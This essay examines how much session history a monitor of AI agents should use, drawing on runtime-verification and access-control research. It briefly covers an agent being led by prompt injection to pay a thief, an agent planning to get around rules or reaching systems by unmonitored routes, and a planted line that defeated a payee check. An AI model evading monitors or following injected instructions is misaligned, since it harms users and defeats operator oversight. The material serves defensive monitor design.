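# How much session history should an AI monitor use? Coverage, predictability and the right to contest a verdict

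## What changes when a verdict depends on earlier actions?

An AI agent is software in which a language model works toward a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching files, sending email or moving money. An organisation can place a second program, called a monitor, between the agent and the systems it acts on. The monitor checks each proposed action before it runs and returns a verdict: allow it, refuse it, or ask a person. Some monitors base the verdict on the proposed action alone, while others also use the agent's earlier actions. A monitor that uses earlier actions can allow an action and then refuse the same action a few minutes later.

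### Agents, tool calls and sessions

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set four working criteria. A system had to run with little supervision, pursue high-level goals, change its environment through tools, and handle under-specified instructions. The goals criterion required at least three tool calls that the system makes on its own, so even the least active product in the survey gives a monitor a sequence of actions to assess.

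According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model that calls a tool "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request with the tool's name and some arguments, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then requests another call or stops. A monitor can check each request before the other code runs it.

The operator (whoever deploys the agent) does not always control that gap. Anthropic's servers run the calls for web search and a few other tools, and the operator can usually see those calls only afterwards. An agent that can write and run code may also reach a system by an unmonitored route. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) concede this limit in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments. All three list an affiliation with a company that builds such monitors.

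A session is a bounded run of related actions by one agent, grouped under one identifier, and the trajectory is the ordered record of actions and results inside it. A session's boundaries matter because limits can apply to each session separately. The Amazon Web Services guide *Create a payment session* gives an example session with a $100 budget and a 60-minute time limit. Once the money or time runs out, the service denies further payments in that session. A new session can come with a new budget, so anyone who can open sessions can reset the spending total.

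A monitor also can't rely on the connection protocol to identify which requests belong together. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, dropped protocol-level sessions in July 2026, so each request is now self-contained. An application that needs continuity can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. That works well for ordinary software, but a monitor that grouped transfers by such a handle would depend on the agent it watches to return the right one.

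### The general form

Two lines describe any monitor of this kind:

vₜ = F(mₜ, aₜ, r)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, eₜ)

Here *t* numbers the events in the session and *v* is the verdict. The monitor state *m* is whatever the monitor keeps of the past. It could be a single number, a set of documents the agent has opened, a label such as "has seen confidential data", or the full transcript. The proposed action, with its arguments, is *a*, and *r* is the version of the rules in force. The procedure *F* computes the verdict from *m*, *a* and *r*. Then *U* computes the new state from the old state and the event *e*, which consists of the action, the verdict and, if the action ran, its result.

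A rule is stateless if *F* returns the same result whatever *m* contains, and history-dependent otherwise. Kaptein and colleagues place ordinary access control at the stateless end, because it checks who is asking and what type of action they want but ignores earlier steps. Their general policy takes the agent's identity, its past steps, the proposed action and a state shared across all the organisation's agents, and returns a probability of violation. The shared state is for cases that span more than one trajectory, such as when a bank's advisory agent hands work to its trading agent across an information barrier. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to need very little of the agent's history, often only the highest sensitivity of any data touched so far, whether a person has approved, and a count of steps.

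### Three transfers

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier three instalments of $2,000 each, and the operator has capped the session's payments at $5,000. The monitor's only state is the total sent so far.

| Transfer | Total before | Amount requested | Verdict | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2,000 | allow | $2,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | allow | $4,000 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $2,000 | refuse | $4,000 |

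The third request is identical to the first, with the same payee and the same amount. The monitor refuses it because $4,000 plus $2,000 is more than $5,000, which can't be seen from the request alone. A rule that capped single transfers at $5,000 would pass all three requests, or a hundred like them. Lowering the cap does not help much. Any cap above zero still allows an unlimited total if the agent makes enough transfers, and a cap below $2,000 would block even the first instalment. Makers of agent wallets seem to agree. Circle, which lets agents send digital dollars, requires anyone setting a global limit to set per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly caps.

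Even this arithmetic involves choices, such as when to count money as spent. Circle counts a token approval, a permission for another program to draw funds, at its full amount on submission, so an over-generous permission uses up more of the cap than it needs to. In the example, if the second payment bounces, *U* has to put $2,000 back, or the third refusal will be based on a wrong total.

The order of actions can also change the verdict. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) is a formal study of defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. One defence it models is a budget on the number of calls. It concludes that the budget limits how many calls happen but doesn't control which ones, and that "whoever calls first wins". A cap on dollars has the same weakness. If a malicious email triggers two transfers to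 a thief and the supplier's instalment comes third, the monitor allows the $4,000 in transfers and blocks the legitimate payment. The cap still limits the loss, since without it the thief could have taken more. But refusing the instalment is a false alarm, meaning a refusal or escalation of a legitimate action.

### Coverage, predictability, reproducibility, contestability

Coverage is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor stops before the harm is done, so it depends on when the monitor acts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, through five general rules. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the 1,931 attacks that had succeeded. The first rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the attacks, and only at that call in 17.7%.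 A monitor that checks calls before they run could in principle have stopped the full 70.1%, but one that reads the log a step late would have missed the 17.7%.

The same rules fired on 36 of 123 benign runs, or 29.3%. Coverage means little without that companion figure, because anyone can have full coverage for nothing: as Kaptein and colleagues point out, an engine that blocks every task has no violations and no completed work. (The AgentDojo figures illustrate the measurement and not the value of memory. The rules looked for an earlier approval, the recordings contained none, and so the verdicts came down to the type of action.)

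Predictability is how well someone who knows the rules and their own record can foresee the verdict. A verdict that depends on history can still be predictable, as the transfer cap shows. A user who can see "$1,000 remaining" knows before asking that a $2,000 transfer will fail. AWS lets developers query the remaining amount for a payment session. If the system hides that number, or lets a second agent draw on the same budget, the cap still stops as much money as before, but the user can no longer plan around it.

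A stateless rule can be much harder to foresee. A monitor might send each transfer, on its own, to a language model for a suspicion score and refuse anything above 70. It keeps no memory, yet the user has no way to work out the score. Reading the written rule may not help either. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested five models on compliance judgements in 20 domains, and many of their correct verdicts hardly changed when the rule was deleted, replaced or negated. The models were far more sensitive to these changes in cases where the rule settled the outcome, so the finding doesn't show that they ignore rules in general, but it does mean that knowing the rule may not be enough to predict the verdict.

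A decision is reproducible if running it again on the same recorded inputs gives the same verdict. Kaptein and colleagues want policy functions to be deterministic for this reason, so that an auditor can recompute any score from the log. The transfer cap is deterministic, but an auditor who has only the third request and starts the total at zero will get "allow". To reproduce the verdict, the auditor also needs the earlier $4,000 total and the rule version. The suspicion score could be reproducible too, if the operator kept the exact model, prompt and settings and ran them without randomness, but that would not make the score easier to predict.

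Contestability is the most loosely defined of the four terms. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on an AI discussion paper, found no consensus on what it is, though most submitters wanted the same processes that apply to human decisions, especially human review. Here, a verdict is contestable if an affected party can learn the grounds for it, dispute them before someone with authority, and have the verdict and its effects undone. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the term more narrowly to mean providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They contrast this with recourse, which aims at a better decision next time. The blocked user has recourse if they can ask for a higher cap or wait for a new session. Contesting the refusal means arguing that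 it was wrong when the monitor made it, for instance because the second payment had bounced and the total should have been $2,000.

That argument is strong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) name three kinds of evidence that should lead decision makers, by their own standards, to reverse a decision. One is evidence that recorded facts are incorrect. Huang and Grote add that it takes less evidence to trigger a review than to overturn a decision. For example, a bank's notice of a failed payment might be enough to open a review, and a corrected total would then decide it. A history-dependent verdict is more exposed to such errors because every earlier event that fed the total may have been recorded wrongly.

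Information alone does not get the instalment paid. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test with three conditions. The affected person must know where to complain, someone neutral must review the case without long delay, and the review must end with reasons the person can follow and a repair of the damage. A cap with a live display fails this test if there is nobody to complain to, however predictable the cap is. An opaque suspicion score might pass if a competent person who can see the grounds for each refusal reviews it within the hour. Whether the law entitles anyone to such a review is a separate question.

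### Who the verdict affects

The agent receives the refusal and may stop, retry or look for another way to finish the task. Its user is left with an unpaid instalment. The operator sets the cap and bears the losses if it is too loose, or the complaints and staff time if it is too tight. An auditor may review the case weeks later with only the decision record, which contains the inputs, rule version, monitor state and output.

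The supplier never chose to deal with an agent and may not know it has done so. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of technical and governance work on agents, judged recovery and contestation to be weakest for people in this position, who may have no access to the agent's interface or its internal trace. Only two of the works it reviewed clearly described recovery or rollback, and the one clear case of contestability came from general design research, not from a running agent. Wrongly allowed actions also harm these people, and restoring the operator's files from a system snapshot does not recall an email that has already been sent.

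### Remember everything, or judge each action alone

Using more session history can let a monitor stop harms that no single action reveals. But each verdict then depends on more information, which someone must see to predict the verdict and store to check it. Two simple answers avoid this trade-off.

One option is to give the monitor the whole trajectory. Reading a customer database and emailing a contractor are both ordinary work, but the email may be a leak if it follows the read. Kekatos and colleagues give similar cases, in which a transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from and a deletion is dangerous because no one approved it. A monitor cannot recover an earlier event that it has discarded. But a full record contains the same sensitive data that the monitor is there to protect, and attackers can write into it. In the AgentDojo replays, one planted line defeated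 a simple check on the payee's origin in 94 to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the check to the lookup that had produced the payee's details stopped this attack.

The other answer is to judge each action alone. With a deterministic rule, identical requests then get identical verdicts, a user can learn the rule once, and an auditor needs only the request, some fixed facts about it and the rule version to check a verdict. But such a rule misses the three transfers, and it can also block too much. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, in which Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues present their own session-aware rules for agents, gives the example of a coding agent that publishes code to GitHub. Publishing is generally fine after an afternoon's work on a feature, but risky after the agent has downloaded an untrusted web page. A monitor without memory would have to forbid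 either downloading or publishing, or ask a person every time, and people tire of approval prompts. Here the stateless rule produces the false alarms, because it refuses harmless uploads along with dangerous ones.

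## Which rules need memory, and how much of it?

Most history-dependent rules need far less than a full transcript. The $5,000 transfer cap needs one running total, and a ban on sending email after opening a confidential file needs only a yes-or-no record of whether the agent has opened one. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind this for ordinary programs in the 2000s, and most of it applies to AI agents.

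### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. The paper models such a monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states, a starting state, and a table that maps the current state and a step to the next state. If the table has no entry for the current state and the program's next step, the monitor stops the program. The automaton's state is the monitor state *m* of the general form, and a missing entry is a refusal.

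One of the paper's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", so the monitor stores only one bit however long the run gets. Reading a file moves the automaton into the second state, which has no transition for sending a message and none back to the first state.

Schneider showed that every rule such a monitor can enforce meets three conditions. Whether a run complies depends on that run alone, not on other runs that might have happened. The rule is prefix-closed, meaning that once the beginning of a run breaks it, nothing that happens later can put that right. And every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, where "safety" means only that some specified bad thing never happens. The prefix condition is needed because the monitor has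 no information about future steps and the run might end at any moment, so it can't let an agent email a contract on the expectation that a manager will approve it afterwards.

A monitor that can only block actions can't enforce a promise to act. If a customer pays for a service, the monitor can stop the provider from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the provider deliver, and a provider that does nothing breaks no rule the monitor can enforce. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, found the same limit for monitors of tool-using agents, which usually refuse one action and let the run continue. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A system could enforce this rule if it could hold payments until the confirmation arrived, but a monitor that must decide before each irreversible payment can't. If it allows the payment,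 the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed. The operator can get close to this rule by requiring approval before payment instead.

More memory doesn't let a monitor determine whether an email leaks a file, because that depends on whether the email would have been different if the file had been different. Even a perfect record of one run contains only what happened. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after any file read, which also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. A monitor with the whole transcript would still produce some of these false alarms.

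The theory also assumes that the monitor identifies each event correctly. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the rule's author must find them all. Ray uses three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments to separate this problem from memory. One caps the total sent to each recipient per day, and another forbids sending anything after the user has revoked access. Both depend on history but are easy to check. The third forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. It needs no history, but it relies on a fallible judgment about whether the text contains personal data.

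### Keeping the events but not their order

Fong's *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (2004) sorts enforceable rules by how much information about the past they use. Its main example is the shallow history automaton, whose state is the set of events the monitor has allowed so far. If the set is *H* and the monitor allows event *a*, the new state is *H* ∪ {*a*}. The set doesn't record the order of events or how many times each occurred. The rule's author can choose only which events to allow in each state.

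Fong proved that a shallow monitor, which records which events have occurred but not their order, can enforce strictly fewer policies than one that keeps the full log. For example, suppose a policy on four events allows only the runs abcd and badc, along with their beginnings. The monitor must then allow only c after ab and only d after ba. But a shallow monitor is in the state {a, b} in both cases, so it has to allow both c and d to permit the two legal runs. It also has to allow d from {a, b, c} and c from {a, b, d}, since the legal runs end that way. It therefore allows the runs abdc and bacd, which the policy forbids.

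The same thing can happen when an agent edits a contract and a manager approves it. The set of actions is the same in either order, but the manager has seen the final text only if the edit came first.

Even so, Fong showed that shallow histories are enough for several well-known security rules. The Chinese Wall rule keeps a consultant from advising competitors. It groups files by company and companies by conflict of interest. The consultant may open a file if they have already opened one from the same company, or if they have opened none from that company's conflict group. An agent that has read only Bank A's files may read more of them, or an oil company's, but not Bank B's. The order in which the agent read its earlier files makes no difference.

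The low-water-mark rule protects trusted data from untrusted input. Every program and file has a trust level. A program may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. It may write only to files, and start only programs, at or below its current level, which stops it from getting a more trusted program to do the writing. Fong derives the level from the set of files read, though a monitor could store just the level. An agent that had read an untrusted web page could still edit scratch files but could not change a production system.

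*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) applies a modern relative of this rule to coding agents, with labels on individual files as well as on the agent. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying the inventory also transferred its "sensitive" label to the report. It would still refuse if the data had passed through more temporary files, whereas a rule that searches the event log for "read, copy, upload" covers only the number of copies written into it. The monitor is somewhat overcautious, because if a script reads a sensitive file and then writes another, it treats the written file as sensitive even if the two have nothing in common.

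The one-out-of-k rule sorts programs into classes by what they do. A browser may open network connections, an editor may open the user's files, and a shell may start other programs. All three may talk to the user. The monitor stores the set of actions it has allowed a program so far, and allows a new action only if that action and everything in the set fit a single class. Once a program has opened a network connection, it can no longer open the user's files, and vice versa. The order in which a program attempts actions affects which ones are refused, because refused actions never enter the set. But the monitor doesn't store that order, and the only history needed to predict its next verdict is what the set contains.

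A set doesn't record how many times an event happened, however. Takata and Seki (2009), in *Comparison of the Expressive Power of Language-Based Access Control Models*, give a small program in which one call is legal only after an odd number of calls to another procedure. The set is the same after one such call as after two. The transfer cap has the same problem, because three payments of $2,000 to the same supplier add only one event to the set. The monitor needs a total, and Ray's daily cap needs a separate total for each recipient.

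Fong points out that the result depends on what counts as an event. If each event includes its position in the run, a set of events contains the complete order, and a "shallow" monitor can enforce anything that a full log can. Real logs nearly always have timestamps, so an operator's claim that a monitor keeps "only a set of events" means little unless the operator also says what each event contains.

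### From no memory to the full log

Fong then extended the method to any summary of the past that the monitor can keep up to date. Two histories with the same summary must still have the same summary after the same next event. "The last two events" meets this condition because the new pair consists of the previous last event and the new event. "The event before last" does not, because updating it requires the last event, which isn't in the summary.

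These summaries form a lattice, a partial order from least to most detailed. A memoryless monitor, which has a single state, is at the bottom, and the full log is at the top. A summary that makes all the distinctions another summary makes, plus at least one more, can enforce strictly more rules.

Many summaries have no such ranking, though. Stack inspection, a mechanism from the Java platform, looks at which procedures are running at the moment. It can enforce "no b while a is running", which a set of past events cannot. But it can't enforce "no b once a has ever run", because a finished procedure leaves no trace on the stack. (Schemes that base a program's rights on its finished calls close that gap, but have had practical troubles of their own.)

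A monitor can also keep a window of recent events. Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi studied what monitors can enforce under a fixed memory limit, using what they call bounded-history automata. The simplest window keeps the last *k* events in order. With *k* = 2, a monitor can enforce the policy that the shallow history automaton could not, because "ab" and "ba" are now different states: it allows c after ab, d after ba, d after bc and c after ad. But this window can't enforce the simpler rule against sending messages after reading a file, because the file read drops out of the window once the agent takes two other actions. A longer window only raises the number of actions the agent must take before sending, whereas a set of past events keeps "file read" for the whole session.

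A monitor sometimes works better if it deletes part of its history. Suppose an agent must redact a document before publishing it, and must redact it again after any edit. If the monitor keeps a plain set of past steps, "redacted" stays in the set forever, so the agent could redact, edit and then publish. If each new step on a document erases the earlier ones, the set contains only that document's latest step, and the monitor can enforce the rule. Fong uses this kind of forgetting for pipelines in which data can go back to an earlier stage, but also proves that there are enforceable rules that no monitor of this kind can enforce, whatever scheme of forgetting it uses.

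### What memory costs a tester

To be sure of a monitor, a tester has to check what it does in every situation the monitor can distinguish from the others. Suppose there are 10 types of event and 20 events have already happened.

| What the monitor keeps | Distinguishable situations | Checks, with 10 possible next actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Last two events, in order | 10² = 100 | 1,000 |
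| Set of event types | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Number of events of each type | 10,015,005 | about 100 million |
| Full ordered history | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ |

The 1,024 sets include the empty one, which occurs only at the start of a session. At a million checks a second, checking every case would take about a hundredth of a second for a monitor that uses the set and more than 30 million years for one that uses the full history.

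These counts show how many situations there are to check, not how much risk there is. A stateless rule with ten cases can let every dangerous sequence through, and nearly all of the 10²⁰ histories may be harmless. The counts are also upper limits, because a rule may treat many situations alike. If one of the ten event types is reading a file, about 12% of the ordered histories contain no file read and the rest contain at least one. For the rule against sending messages after a file read, a tester has to cover only those two groups, even if the monitor stores the whole log.

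The memory a rule needs can be defined exactly as the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything affecting which future actions are legal. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on agents that must obey a policy, calls any summary that keeps all of this information validity-preserving. The full history always qualifies. The smallest such summary treats two pasts as the same whenever exactly the same continuations are legal after both. In practice, according to the paper, a validity-preserving summary might combine the current state of the rule checker, the agent's permissions, any identifiers that later actions must match, and the remaining budget.

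The tester can merge situations this way only if they know the rule. If the monitor is a language model that reads the transcript, nobody can predict which transcripts it will treat alike. A different file name or an extra polite sentence might change the verdict, so the tester again has to sample from an enormous number of cases.

Counters can also make a policy harder to analyse. Ray considered whether a tool could check in advance that a written policy isn't vacuous. For caps whose totals only go up, a program can always work this out, although it may take a long time. With two counters that can also go down, and rules that test whether they have reached zero, no program can do so in every case. This matters for payments, because a refund or a bounced transfer lowers a total. The monitor runs just as well either way, since adding and subtracting is easy, but the operator may lose a general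 method for analysing the rules before anyone relies on them.

### Updating a few bits instead of re-reading the log

Engineers often write history-dependent rules in past-time temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of guardrails for agents, uses three of these operators. PREVIOUS means that something held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that a matching event occurred at some earlier point, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. Rules that use these operators can require an agent to read a record before changing it, or allow a change only once even if the agent retries after an unclear response. The rule writer can also limit an operator to one user, conversation or resource, so that a rule about the previous observation of one order doesn't match an observation of a different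 order.

It may look as if the monitor has to search the log each time. Havelund and Rosu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), showed that it needs to look only one step back. Take the rule that an agent may publish a document only if a manager has approved it and nobody has edited it since. The monitor stores one bit, *s*, and updates it at every event:

sₜ = approveₜ or (sₜ₋₁ and not editₜ)

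| Event | *s* before | Verdict | *s* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | allow | 1 |
| Publish | 1 | allow | 1 |
| Edit | 1 | allow | 0 |
| Publish | 0 | refuse | 0 |
| Approve | 0 | allow | 1 |
| Publish | 1 | allow | 1 |

One bit can distinguish "edit, then approve" from "approve, then edit", which an unordered set of all past events cannot do. Havelund and Rosu wrote a program that turns any formula of this kind into monitoring code. The code needs about one bit for each temporal operator in the formula, however long the run is.

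The wording of a time limit can determine whether a monitor still needs only a little memory. Gunadi and Tiu (2013), in *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic*, built monitors into the Android operating system, where apps can generate thousands of events an hour. They showed that a rule of the form "within the last *n* seconds" needs only one stored timestamp per operator. If a rule requires an approval in the last ten minutes, the monitor can keep just the latest approval, because if that one is too old, all the others are too. But if the rule requires an approval between five and ten minutes old, to allow for second thoughts, the latest approval may be too recent while an earlier one qualifies, so the monitor has to keep a list of approvals.

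Rules about particular values can also make the monitor's state grow. If an agent may email only addresses that it has looked up in the company directory, the monitor must store every such address. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) explains that a temporal rule without data values always has a monitor whose size doesn't depend on the length of the log, but a rule that ranges over values may not. An attacker can also forge stored values, like the planted line in the replays by Kekatos and colleagues.

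Some tools re-read the whole record. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks whether agents follow the behaviour specified for their skills, expands a temporal rule over all the recorded tool calls and gives the resulting formula to a logic solver. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (Bauer, Goré and Tiu, 2009) analyses the computational complexity of re-checking a full history in a language that can express both Chinese Wall and one-out-of-k rules. If the policy and the history can both grow, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. If the policy is fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the length of the history. Re-reading the log is therefore often practical, though many rules don't require it.

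### Do agents need policies on whole paths?

The fullest case for using everything comes from Kaptein and colleagues, who call an agent's execution path "the central object for effective runtime governance". An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list the dangerous sequences by inspecting a fixed workflow. They therefore define every policy as a function of the complete path so far:

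πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent, *Pᵢ* its completed steps, *s\** the proposed action and Σ the state shared across agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy *j*.

This general form is hard to fault because a function that receives the whole path can compute any summary of it, which is also why the full log is at the top of Fong's lattice. The form covers everything a policy may use, but an operator can't learn from it how much a policy needs. Kaptein and colleagues give eight example policies, which are a fair test of that.

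| Example policy | What it needs from the past |
|---|---|
| Agent's definition is unchanged | nothing |
| Required documentation exists | nothing |
| Agent runs only in permitted hours | nothing |
| Privacy check before use of personal data | whether a check has occurred |
| Human approval before external actions | whether an approval has occurred |
| Limit on sending sensitive data out | highest sensitivity of data touched so far |
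| Information barrier between departments | which sides of the barrier agents have touched |
| Maximum number of steps | a count |

None of the eight uses the order of past events. The two "whether" policies and the sensitivity limit work from a shallow history. The information barrier is close to a Chinese Wall, except that the monitor has to pool several agents' sets. Only the step limit can't be checked from a set of event types, and one number is enough to check it. Kaptein and colleagues describe a small state vector, updated at each step, as exact for all eight.

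Writing down the state also exposes a weak rule. The approval policy, as stated, needs one bit of memory, which is never reset, so a manager who approves one external email has in effect approved every external action for the rest of the task. A longer history would not fix this, because the policy requires only that an approval appear somewhere in the path. A better rule would tie the approval to a particular message, or make it expire after an edit, as in the publishing example. Either version would still need very little memory.

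A better reason to store the full path is that a summary is sufficient only for the rules its designer had in mind. If the operator adds a rule halfway through a session, or investigates an incident that no rule covered, they can't recover the details that the summary left out. But storing the full path doesn't require every verdict to depend on it.

Harm can also build up across many steps that each look acceptable. Kaptein and colleagues concede that their framework catches "incidental violations" but can't anticipate an agent that plans how to get around the rules. They suggest simulating how the run might continue before allowing the next step. That would add a forecast rather than more memory, and they leave open whether it could work without making verdicts random.

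Kaptein and colleagues combine policies in a way that makes verdicts harder to foresee, however much history the policies use. Their monitor computes the chance that at least one policy is violated as 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), which treats the policies as independent. If ten policies each give an action a score of 0.07, the combined score is about 0.52. An operator who blocks anything above 0.5 would refuse the action, even though each policy's score is far below that threshold. A user who knew all ten rules and their own complete record could still fail to foresee the refusal. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems, and say that the scores in their company's product indicate severity and are not yet calibrated probabilities.

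The case for giving a monitor the full session history is strongest when nobody has managed to write down the rule it should apply. For example, an operator may want to know whether an agent has drifted from its assigned task, or whether a series of odd requests amounts to an attack. Nobody can say which details of the session are unnecessary for these judgements, so nobody can show that a shorter summary keeps everything the monitor needs.

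## What went wrong when access control began to remember?

A monitor that keeps only a small summary of the past can still cause problems, especially if events can only remove rights, never restore them. Researchers encountered this problem in the 2000s, when they tried to close a gap in how Java and Microsoft's .NET platform decided what a piece of code could do. Their fix blocked attacks that the older mechanism had allowed, but it also blocked harmless programs and gave programs a new way to leak secrets.

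### Stack inspection and its gap

A Java or .NET program often combines code from several sources, such as the company's own code, a library and a plug-in from a website. The platform gives each piece of code a fixed set of permissions, called its static rights, usually based on where it came from. A library on the local disk might be allowed to do anything, while the plug-in can use only temporary files.

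Stack inspection prevents the plug-in from getting around its limits by having the library delete a file for it. The platform keeps a call stack, a list of the procedures that have started but not yet finished. It allows a file to be deleted only if every procedure on the stack has the right to delete. If the plug-in called the library, it is still on the stack, so the platform blocks the deletion. Trusted code can override this check by explicitly asserting its own rights.

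Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, pointed out that stack inspection protects a library from its callers but doesn't protect a caller from the code it calls. Their smallest example is a fragment of a trusted library:

m(); File.Delete(s);

The library calls the procedure m and then deletes the file named in s. A plug-in may have replaced m with its own version, which changes s to the name of the password file. By the time the library calls Delete, m has finished and left the stack. The platform finds only trusted code on the stack and deletes the password file.

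### Rights that stay lost

Abadi and Fournet proposed computing rights from all the code that has run, including code that has finished. The platform keeps a set of current rights and updates it whenever a piece of code runs:

current rights ← current rights ∩ static rights of that code

Suppose the library may read, write and delete files, and m may only read them.

| Step | Rights under stack inspection | Rights under the history model |
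|---|---|---|
| Library starts | read, write, delete | read, write, delete |
| m runs | read | read |
| m returns | read, write, delete | read |
| Library calls File.Delete(s) | deletion allowed | deletion refused |

The history model blocks the deletion whether or not m changed s, so the library's author doesn't have to check for tampering, which they often can't do. In another of Abadi and Fournet's examples, a plug-in changes the name of a temporary file and then raises a false "out of memory" error. The library's error handler deletes what it takes to be the temporary file. Stack inspection allows the deletion because the plug-in has left the stack by then. The history model blocks it because the right to delete was lost when the plug-in ran.

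To use the history model, the platform needs to store only one set of rights, which may fit in a few bits, and doesn't need a log of calls. A program never has more rights under this model than under stack inspection, given the same static rights and the paper's rules for procedure calls. Moving an old program to the new model could therefore cause extra refusals but shouldn't make it less secure.

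Abadi and Fournet also thought their model was easier to understand. They wrote that for most programmers the effects of stack inspection are "difficult to predict (and even to interpret)". In the history model, an ordinary variable holds the current rights, and a program can read it before trying to delete anything. The history model uses more of the past than stack inspection does, but its next verdict is easier to predict, much as a transfer cap is easier to plan around when the balance is visible.

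This argument was based on the model's design. Abadi and Fournet had not yet built the model into .NET, and they reported no study of programmers using it. The variable also gives only the rights a program has now, so if a plug-in may have replaced m, the library's author can't tell in advance which rights will be left when m returns.

### Refusals caused by harmless code

The history model removes rights because less trusted code ran, even if that code had nothing to do with the later action. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) gives an example with two components. F may write to any file, and G has no permissions at all. F runs G, which prints "The program has started", and then F tries to open a password file for writing. The platform blocks this, although G did not choose the file or affect what F does with it.

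If F opens the file first and runs G afterwards, the program works. Pistoia and colleagues worried that this dependence on order would confuse users, and that developers would miss such failures unless they happened to test the components in the order that triggers them. They based their examples on problems that arose as developers adapted Eclipse, a widely used programming environment, to run with Java's security checks turned on.

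Anyone with a list of the code that ran can recompute the intersection and reproduce the verdict on F. The verdict is also easy to explain, since G ran first and G can't write files. But F's developer could fairly object that this is a poor reason to refuse F. An accurate record doesn't settle that objection, because the fault is in the rule.

### What a lost right can reveal

In *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow*, Banerjee and Naumann (2005) found that a program could use the history model to leak a secret. In their example, a trusted program turns on a permission *p*. If a secret value is true, it calls a procedure that lacks *p*, and otherwise it does nothing. It then tests whether it still has *p* and writes the answer somewhere public.

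The program never copies the secret, but *p* is missing exactly when the secret is true. Under stack inspection the attack fails because *p* comes back when the procedure returns, so the test gives the same result whether the secret is true or false.

Banerjee and Naumann proposed checking programs for this leak before they run. In a branch that depends on a secret, the program may call only procedures that hold every permission that could be on at that point. Such a call can't remove any of those permissions, so they don't show whether it happened. But the rule also forbids harmless calls to less trusted code in those branches.

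The leak depends on programs being able to test their rights, the same feature that made the model easier to predict. An AI monitor could have a similar problem. For example, an assistant might open a company's merger file only if a merger is under way, and then lose the right to email outsiders. A contractor who asks it for a routine email and gets a refusal would have evidence that a merger is under way.

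Designers can restrict who sees the monitor state. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022), a tutorial on tracking sensitive data through programs, warns that labels can encode secrets. In the language it studies, a program can look up the label on a piece of data, but the result gets its own label and is protected like other sensitive data. Pistoia and colleagues went further. In their formal model, a failed check on a value's label stops the program, because a program that could detect the failure and carry on could use the labels to store and pass on information. Stopping the program keeps the secret, but the program then has no chance to respond to the refusal.

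### Label creep

The same loss of rights occurs in information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label to whatever the data influences. A label might list who may see the data, or record how much to trust it. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes label creep as the point where a program's own label becomes so restrictive that the program can't do anything useful.

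Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a security system for AI agents, give the arithmetic. A session's label has two parts, a set of permitted readers *R* and a trust level *t*. After the agent takes in *n* pieces of data, each with its own readers *Aᵢ* and trust level *rᵢ*, the label is

R = R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

t = min(t₀, r₁, …, rₙ)

The monitor computes readership as an intersection and trust as a minimum, so further reading can never widen the readership or raise the trust. Kravchenko and colleagues proved that if the monitor blocks a call because the readership is too narrow or the trust too low, nothing the agent reads afterwards can clear the block.

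One mistaken label therefore affects the rest of the session. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen may all see an agent's work, and the agent opens a lunch menu that someone has wrongly marked "Ana only". From then on, the monitor blocks the agent from sending Ben anything, including documents he wrote himself. A wrong label is also harder to correct than a wrong total. If a payment bounces, the monitor can subtract $2,000 from the total. But the stored set {Ana} doesn't record which document removed Ben, or whether another document would have removed him anyway. To recompute the set without the mistake, the monitor needs the label of everything the agent has read.

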